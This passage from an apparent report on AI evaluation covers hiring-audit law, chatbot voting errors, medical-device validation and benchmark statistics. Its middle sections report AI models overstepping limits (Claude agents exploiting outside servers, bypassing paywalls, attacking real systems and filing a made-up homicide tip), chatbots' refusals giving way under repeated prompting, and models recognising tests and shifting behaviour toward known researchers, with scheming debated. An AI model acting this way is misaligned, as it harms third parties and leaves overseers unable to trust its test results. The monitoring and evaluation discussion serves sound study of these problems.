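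### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 made the comparison of selection rates compulsory in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least 10 business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at $500.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using its tool, although it might be liable under other discrimination laws.

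The law doesn't require paired tests or any check that the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose people at random would get excellent ratios. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the audits disparate impact studies because they measure only that type of bias, and only for race and gender.

For that study, student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report might be violating the law, using a tool that falls outside it, or using no tool at all. An outsider can't tell which, so the missing reports don't show that about 95 percent of the employers broke the law. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

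The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can request this information. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases that the department had missed. A gap this large suggests that the reviewers applied different standards, or that some had barely looked. If two graders of the retailer's tool had disagreed this much, an examiner would have set their results aside until somebody found out why.

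DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists problems including inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, but until it does, the law mainly produces evidence about employers willing to publish it.

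### Seven chatbots and the voting questions

Anyone can inspect a public chatbot's outputs without an employer's cooperation. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots and AI search tools real voters' questions. The study was part of McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), a story for the US public radio network NPR.

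In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. According to Bot Mutiny, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent, so the overall rate describes none of the products well.

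Anthropic objected that some safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had collected part of the data through its API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar, Bot Mutiny reports.

A paired test that changes only the interface could resolve this kind of dispute. Testers would ask both versions the same questions on the same day, and graders would mark the answers without knowing which version gave them. But Anthropic has since updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, so a new test might not show what voters saw in October. The saved answers from that month are now the best evidence. If the two versions did differ, the web figure would be the relevant one for voters, and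 the other figure for a company that builds an election service on Claude.

Error rates also depend heavily on the task. When The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county, they failed to give an address's congressional district 48 percent of the time (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). This figure doesn't contradict the 14 percent. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026) points out that newsrooms were printing figures from different studies, question sets and months.

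NPR also tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter. Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group said his team calls these "leaky refusals". An examiner who graded only the first reply in each conversation would have given all five a perfect score.

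None of the chatbots recommended candidates to the third voter, an independent. Either the lack of a party or the choice of issue could explain this, because the independent cared about the cost of living, the liberal about abortion rights and the conservative about guns. NPR would have had to vary party and issue separately to find out which mattered.

OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if the test is used to estimate how often voters get such lists. But a single list is enough to show that a chatbot has broken a rule against ever recommending candidates.

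### Anthropic's review of unintended actions

When an AI system acts on its own, the people affected may not know there is an output to inspect. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites. Models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that the owners charge for, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

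In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form for tips and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic could therefore establish that the model had made up the sighting by comparing the tip with the page, even if Anthropic knew nothing else about the murder.

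An examiner also needs the model's instructions to judge whether it disobeyed. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, so part of the fault lies with the model and part with whoever wrote the instructions. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) observes that neither Anthropic's report nor the police statement establishes why the model wrote the tip.

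The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so the police hadn't known about it and no detective had acted on it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

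Anthropic took 81 days to notify the police. For the first 72, it had the record but didn't know what was in it, which is a failure of inspection. The remaining nine days, after it found out, concern its reporting procedures. An examiner should separate the two periods because they have different causes. The wider review of model activity had begun in July, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), so even a company actively searching its logs took weeks to reach this record.

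The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search turned up four incidents in which models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. That is about one incident in 120 million transcripts, far too rare for random sampling to find reliably, so software has to do most of the reading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that search past transcripts, and a classifier that blocks certain actions before they happen and alerts a human.

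A search that finds four incidents may have missed others. An examiner could estimate how many by planting transcripts of known incidents and checking what share the search finds. Anthropic evidently had doubts too, because in October it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Whether to sample real use

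Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that they are observing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced by having people evaluate random interactions, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

Transluce itself found that models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. This is a strong argument for Chiodo's side, because records of ordinary use come from conversations with no particular sign of an audit. The records also contain requests that no tester would think of.

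Steinhardt is right that a record exists only once the model has acted. This may be tolerable for a wrong registration deadline, since a company can correct the next answer, but a record of a cyberattack comes too late to prevent it. Random samples are also least useful for the rare, severe events that people most want to anticipate, as the 481 million transcripts show.

New problems sometimes appear first in a mild form. Most of the actions in Anthropic's October review did little damage, but a model that bypasses a paywall when it should stop may later bypass a more important restriction. An examiner who had noticed this behavior in the summer's logs could have designed tests for it. Sampling real use can therefore help examiners anticipate problems, provided somebody reads the records soon enough and investigates small oddities.

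A stored record can also be edited and rerun to test how a model would act in a situation that hasn't occurred. Anthropic did this with one of the cybersecurity incidents, in which the model had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then ran the model again. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Its false belief about being in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attack, which no sample of past records could have shown. However, edited transcripts may look artificial to a model, which brings back some of the problem that Chiodo wanted to avoid.

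## Performance before deployment

Before deployment, a system has made no real decisions to sample, so evidence about its performance has to come from cases that testers choose. The tester is usually the provider, and several of its choices can raise the score without improving the system. An examiner therefore needs to know how the provider built the test before giving the result much weight.

### Building a sound test

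In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA recommends that test cases generally come from different clinical sites than the data used to build the model, and that the maker keep developers from accessing them. Data from a single clinic can contain accidental clues. If a clinic photographs melanomas with a ruler beside them but harmless moles without one, a model can score well by detecting rulers. Test photographs from the same clinic wouldn't expose this.

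Test cases should also resemble the people on whom clinicians will use the device, both in the severity of their disease and in the equipment used to examine them. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A maker may clean its training data, but it should process test data only in ways that match real use. The maker of Product X broke this rule when it dropped 80 patients with incomplete records.

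The reference standard for Product X is a blood test. For many scans, the best available standard is the opinion of several clinicians, who can be wrong or disagree. The FDA therefore asks how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were, what information they had and how much their answers varied. It also asks what the maker did with equivocal cases. Leaving them out makes the evaluation easier, because cases that divide experts are often hard for software too.

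A test result means little without a comparison with current practice. A tool that detects 90 percent of cancers would help radiologists who detect 80 percent on their own, but it would be no replacement for those who detect 95 percent. The tool and the radiologists should read the same scans, since one set might be easier than another. If the tool only gives advice, the test should compare radiologists who use it with radiologists who don't. A tool that outperforms radiologists on its own may add nothing if they ignore it, and may do harm if they defer to its mistakes.

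The FDA also asks for results by subgroup, with a confidence interval for every estimate. Suppose a tool detects cancer in 90 of 100 patients who have it. The 95 percent interval for the detection rate is about 83 to 94 percent. If 20 of those patients were under 40 and the tool detected cancer in 18 of them, the rate is again 90 percent, but the interval is about 70 to 97 percent. The test can't rule out that the tool misses more than a quarter of cancers in patients under 40.

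### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A flagged patient wants to know how likely she is to have the condition, which is the positive predictive value. This value depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested.

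For 1,000 patients and a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the numbers are as follows.

| | 20 percent prevalence | 2 percent prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69 percent | 18 / 116 = 16 percent |

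As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A specialist clinic where a fifth of patients have the condition could reasonably act on most of the alarms. If the same software were used in general screening, five out of six alarms would be false.

Testers often include a far higher proportion of patients with the condition than a clinic would see, because a random sample of 1,000 people at 2 percent prevalence contains only about 20 who have it. This is a legitimate way to measure sensitivity and specificity, but it changes the predictive value. If half the test patients have the condition, the predictive value in the study is 90 percent, and quoting that figure in a brochure would badly mislead the screening clinic. The examiner should recalculate the predictive value using the clinic's own prevalence.

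Overall accuracy can be misleading here. At 2 percent prevalence, a program that clears everybody is 98 percent accurate but finds none of the cases, while the test in the table is only 90 percent accurate.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the patients and the alarm cutoff as well as the software. A program that detects advanced tumours may miss early ones, so its sensitivity falls in a clinic that sees milder disease. Lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Where users can change the cutoff, the FDA wants results for each setting.

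### From stored records to a comparative trial

Medical developers usually start with internal validation and then move to external validation, which the CORE-MD score also rewards. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals deployed. An evaluation found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients.

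The next step is usually silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the system processes current patients' data but clinicians can't see its outputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that current data reflect the real mix of cases, equipment and working routines, which stored data may not.

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, silently ran a model for six months in 2024 to predict how long heart patients would stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the hospital compared the predictions for 1,052 admissions with the actual stays. Clinicians never saw the predictions, so they couldn't adjust a child's care to fit them. Alarms need the same precaution, because if a sepsis alarm prompts early treatment and the patient stays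 well, a correct warning looks like a false one.

Silent running can also help a team prepare for live use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team in Britain's National Health Service ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode and used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that hospitals run and describe silent trials differently, and that formal guidance is lacking. An examiner should at least ask whether the software version stayed the same throughout the trial and whether any clinician saw the outputs. The trial plan should also state what happens if the silent system flags an urgent case that clinicians have missed.

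A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would notice an output, believe it or act on it. To find out, a few clinicians use the system under close supervision while researchers record errors, overrides and delays. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers how to report these early live studies, which are normally too small to show that patients benefit.

A comparative trial can show whether an AI tool improves patient outcomes. The strongest design randomly assigns the tool to patients or clinics, so the groups should otherwise be similar and a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the tool. The number of patients needed depends on the outcome. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the death rate from 2 to 1.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group. A maker can often show accuracy on stored scans with only a few hundred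 patients.

### What device regulators require

Most AI medical devices in the United States never go through such a trial. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counted 950 authorisations up to June 2024 and found that 97 percent came through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Devices without an equivalent can use the De Novo pathway, and the riskiest need premarket approval. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that a large share of later clearances rest on a small number of De Novo decisions, so weak evidence for one of those early devices can affect many later ones.

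The recommendations in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance would not be binding even once the guidance is final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the agency listed finalising the draft among its top priorities for the next 12 months.

The FDA has already finalised its guidance on later changes to a model. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they might have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The maker of Product X might plan to retrain it every six months and release a new version only if it meets the limits on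 misses and false alarms in a fresh set of patients. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. For example, the maker would need one before using Product X to look for a different disease.

In the EU, a maker must produce a clinical evaluation, and a notified body reviews the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in a higher risk class. EU law generally requires new clinical investigations only for implants and the highest-risk devices, with some exceptions. Most makers of AI software can therefore rely on existing data if these are "sufficient", a term that Fraser and colleagues found unclear. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* also criticizes the lack of guidance on methods. It reports that in 2025 Prof. Valmed became the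 first language model to receive a CE mark as a moderate-risk device. The product answers clinicians' questions from a curated set of guidelines and published literature.

In the EU, a notified body generally has to approve significant changes to a device. The AI Act has its own version of a change plan for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. These AI Act rules don't yet apply to AI built into regulated products.

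Generative AI is hard to assess with these methods because it accepts open-ended questions and its answers vary. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a different approach that borrows from how hospitals assess clinicians. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes tests of a device's knowledge, analysis, safety and communication, followed by clinical confirmation. This could be silent running or a prospective study, which follows patients forward from a planned start, though the FDA suggests that some devices may not need one. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the maker must evaluate the finished device, so a good score for the underlying model would not be enough.

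The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This may be reasonable where an error is easy to notice and reverse, but it would be a poor trade-off for a tool whose misses go unnoticed. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear that none of this is policy yet.

### How often devices had prospective evidence

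Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 to a registered clinical trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. A quarter of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and companies sponsored all but two.

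Earlier reviews counted different things. The radiology review looked at how makers tested each device, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* recorded the study designs that makers reported. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites another review of 903 devices.

| Review | Devices | Prospective evidence | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
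| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | 34 with a registered trial (2.5 percent) | Not stated |
| *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* | 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | 33 (5 percent) | Not stated |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691, to 2023 | 49 of the 305 that stated how they collected data (16 percent) | 6 of the 368 that gave study details (1.6 percent) |
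| Review cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* | 903, to August 2024 | 8 percent of investigations | 2 percent |

The newest count probably understates how much testing took place. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's device summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't link to. They found trials for three of 1,059 radiology devices, while the radiology review found prospective testing for 33 of 717. They describe all 34 trials as prospective in their abstract, but class four as retrospective in their table.

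The 16 percent in the table, by contrast, is too high, because makers that ran a prospective study have every reason to report it and more than half the devices had no stated method of data collection. The 49 prospective studies come to 7 percent of all 691 devices. Prospective evidence is uncommon by either figure, and randomised evidence is rare.

A tool that measures an organ on a scan hardly needs a trial measuring its effect on deaths, because a radiologist can check the outline. The shortage of trials matters more for tools that influence treatment or that nobody can easily check. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled as validated ones. Careful makers may both run more studies and build better devices, so the studies may not explain the whole difference.

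### Testing general-purpose models

A medical device can be tested for its stated use, but a general-purpose model has many possible uses, so its developers have to test a range of abilities, including some they don't want anyone to use. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in software. Misuse tests measure how much it would help somebody cause harm.

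Misuse tests need a comparison with current practice too, since a determined person already has a search engine. If 12 of 40 novices complete a hazardous planning exercise with the model's help, and 10 of 40 complete it with only a search engine, the model seems to add 5 percentage points to the completion rate. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 points lower to 24 points higher, so the developer can't cite this result as evidence that the model adds little danger.

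A model that refuses dangerous questions may still be able to answer them. Testers therefore measure ability on a version with few safeguards, then test whether people can get past the safeguards on the release version. Expert attackers, or red-teamers, do most of this second kind of testing. In work on harm rates, Kaur explains why a failed attack is informative only if it would probably have worked on an unsafe model. An examiner should ask how many experts took part, how long they had and whether they could adapt their attacks to the model's replies.

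GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a US pilot in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, tests whether a system performs as advertised, has people attack it, and also watches people use it in realistic scenarios. Watching them can reveal harms that nobody thought to write test questions about.

The score also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. They can give the model tools, better instructions, more time to reason, further training or more attempts. If a model solves a task on 10 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

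1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent

An attacker who can recognise a success and try again has close to an 88 percent chance of getting a correct answer from the model, while someone who needs one on the first attempt has a 10 percent chance. A developer who reports only the lower figure in a misuse test understates the danger.

A low score is evidence that a model can't do a task only if the testers tried hard to get a higher one. If they double the budget and the score still rises, they haven't found the model's limit. According to Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, NIST's draft guidance on automated tests covers limits on time, cost and the amount of text a model may generate, as well as the software that lets the model work in steps.

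When an AI agent does somebody's work, the examiner may care more about consistency. An agent that completes a task 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of completing ten independent tasks without a failure. Partly for this reason, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to consider research on the reliability of agents.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

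Much of the evidence about general-purpose models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. A model might score well on a "reasoning" benchmark because its training data included similar questions, or badly because it puts the right answer in the wrong format. If a model gets 90 percent of the answers right and formats 80 percent of them correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent, an automatic marker gives it 72 percent.

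In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They filtered 46,114 papers by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts read the remaining papers. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Seventy-eight percent of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, which is common for concepts like harmlessness. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32 percent included a human baseline, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

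A benchmark can test less than its name suggests because of how its questions were chosen. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students sit it without calculators. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model would handle larger numbers.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.52). The review also covers only benchmarks with a published paper at these conferences, not the private tests that developers now use heavily.

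One way to test a benchmark is to check whether its scores correlate more closely with those of other tests of the same ability than with those of tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach from psychology to 56 benchmarks. If a "safety" benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as a general knowledge test, it may mostly be measuring general ability. An examiner who has scores for a dozen models can do a rough version of this check in an afternoon.

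### How uncertain a score is

NIST issued new statistical guidance in February 2026. According to its announcement, *New Report*, analysts commonly rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance and misjudge uncertainty.

An invented example shows how all this can happen in a single number. A model answers 500 questions ten times each. It gets 400 of them right every time and 100 wrong every time, so it scores 80 percent. An analyst who treats the 5,000 answers as independent calculates a margin of error of ±1.1 points:

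1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000) = 0.011

But the nine repeats added no information about how the model handles other questions, so the calculation for new questions of the same type should use 500, which gives ±3.5 points. If the examiner cares only about these 500 questions, there's no visible uncertainty, because the model gave the same result every time. A developer that claims a 2-point lead over a competitor needs to say whether the claim covers only the questions tested or also new questions of the same type.

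Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model for such data. In a simple version, the probability p that the AI model answers question i correctly is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bᵢ

where a reflects the AI model's ability and bᵢ how easy the question is. The analysis treats the questions as a sample from a larger set, so it can estimate performance on questions that nobody has asked yet. It also shows which questions are unusually hard, and an item that every strong model fails may simply have a wrong answer key. NIST reports that Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three popular benchmarks, and that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches. The estimates still depend on the assumption that the questions resemble the tasks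 in the claim.

A companion document, NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to run and report the tests. The draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid drawing conclusions beyond a benchmark's scope. Adoption is voluntary.

### Leaked questions and lucky runs

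A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for the possibility that the questions were in the model's training data. Public benchmarks often end up there because developers collect text from the internet, where people post and discuss the questions. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old material makes this more likely, and 38 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

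An examiner who can't search the training data can write new questions of the same type and difficulty. If a model scores 85 percent on the public set and 70 percent on the new one, while older models score about the same on both, the public questions probably leaked into its training data. Rewording the public questions takes less work but detects less leakage, since a model may remember the solutions as well as the wording. NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A blind dataset is useful only while it remains secret, and each test on a developer's own servers risks revealing the questions.

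Reporting only the best of many runs is harder to spot because every reported number can be true. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are all 80 percent accurate, and tests each on its own random set of 500 questions. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the highest of the 20 will on average be about 83.3 percent. If the developer tested that version again on a new random set, it would probably score about 80 percent.

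The remedy is to choose a version using one set of cases and report its score on another set that wasn't used to choose it. The FDA's draft asks makers to explain any differences between the tested and released versions, partly to ensure that nobody adjusted the model opportunistically after seeing the test data. An examiner can also ask for a log of every test run, including abandoned ones. If a provider can't say how many versions it tried, the published margin of error is probably too small.

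### Models that detect a test

A fresh, secret and well-chosen test can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and a training programme called MATS that measured how well models recognise tests. The researchers gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best models were nearly as good as people, particularly when the transcripts showed an agent at work. They also tended to overestimate the likelihood that a transcript came from a test.

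A test result can still be valid when the model recognises that it is being tested. A pupil who knows they are sitting an arithmetic exam still has to do the arithmetic. Recognition becomes a problem when the model can choose the behaviour being tested, such as whether to follow a rule or hide an ability. Anthropic's readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2 did not establish how much such choices changed.

Measuring the change requires a paired test, such as *User awareness in frontier models*, Transluce's August 2026 study of how models respond to the user's apparent identity. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and invented members of the US public. Claude saw an email address and a short note on the user's background, much as it would in Anthropic's coding tool.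 It then did four kinds of task, with about 100 items each: predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading another answer and handling a borderline harmful request.

Compared with ordinary users, the well-known AI figures made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve hard problems. Its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about as often for both groups. The invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the name seem to matter.

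The effects are larger for certain people than these averages suggest. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the typical variation among ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. Developers' staff do much of the testing before release, so a shift like this could affect the evidence a company later shows to an examiner.

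The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 after correcting for the number of models. No model showed a significant increase. In a full repeat on GLM-5.2 with all 280 identities, the largest effects were again mostly among safety researchers, but Askell ranked only 45th. Testers therefore can't avoid the problem by removing a short list of names.

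The models' reasoning gave little warning. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning included mentions of a possible test in 1.5 percent of trials and of a recognisable user in 0.84 percent. Among the 24 models, mentions of the user were common in some older ones, appearing in 64 percent of GLM-4.6's traces. They appeared in under 3 percent of traces from the latest GPT and Claude models, but in 63 percent of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

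Zhong and colleagues ran a small pilot and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect. They dropped several that didn't, including one in which the model judged whether a transcript contained reward hacking. An examiner therefore can't use the four tasks to estimate how common such shifts are across all tasks. The study also measured mostly what models say about themselves and how they grade, not how well they perform in critical work. And it varied who was asking, which is related to whether a model detects a test but isn't the same thing.

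Researchers disagree about why models change their behaviour under test. Many interpret it as scheming, in which a model pretends to be well behaved to avoid modification. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* argues instead that models act out what AI researchers seem to expect in order to please them. Among other evidence, it reports that models still show signs of test awareness when researchers tell them they are in real use. If this explanation is right, some test results make models look more dangerous than they are, while scheming would make some models look safer than they are.

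Even without settling that dispute, an examiner can make a test harder for the model to recognise by running it in the deployer's real software, with ordinary names and files. The examiner can also add an obvious sign of a test to a random half of the cases. If both halves give the same results, the sign made little difference, though the model may have recognised the unmarked cases as tests too. If the results differ, the provider shouldn't quote the better one as the model's performance.

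## Performance after deployment

A system can pass a well-designed test and still perform badly a year later. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data keep changing. The simplest kind of drift occurred at the nurse's bank, where the share of applicants with gaps in their files rose.

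The same inputs can come to predict different outcomes. If a new drug halves the deaths from a disease, a model trained on earlier patients will overestimate the risk for everyone who takes it. New users can also change the results. Specialists who tested a tool that reads medical scans may have ignored its odder suggestions, while the general clinics that buy it later might follow them. Changes to other systems can cause errors too, for example when a laboratory starts reporting glucose in different units. People also respond to the system itself. Job applicants learn which phrases a screening tool rewards, and doctors treat the patients a model flags, which may prevent the outcome it predicted.

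### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released the sepsis model from the previous section. The model scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that nobody had adequately evaluated the model despite its widespread use.

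That study covered 27,697 adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers compared the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes, with records of who developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so about 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so it seldom alerted doctors to sepsis they didn't already suspect.

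The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that treatment is about to start. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores generated after clinicians had acted.

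Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the researchers' low alert threshold, which it said would suit a rapid response team but not ordinary ward staff. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the model's low AUC, which summarises performance at all thresholds.

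Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's own figures may therefore have been right for some hospitals but were a poor guide for others.

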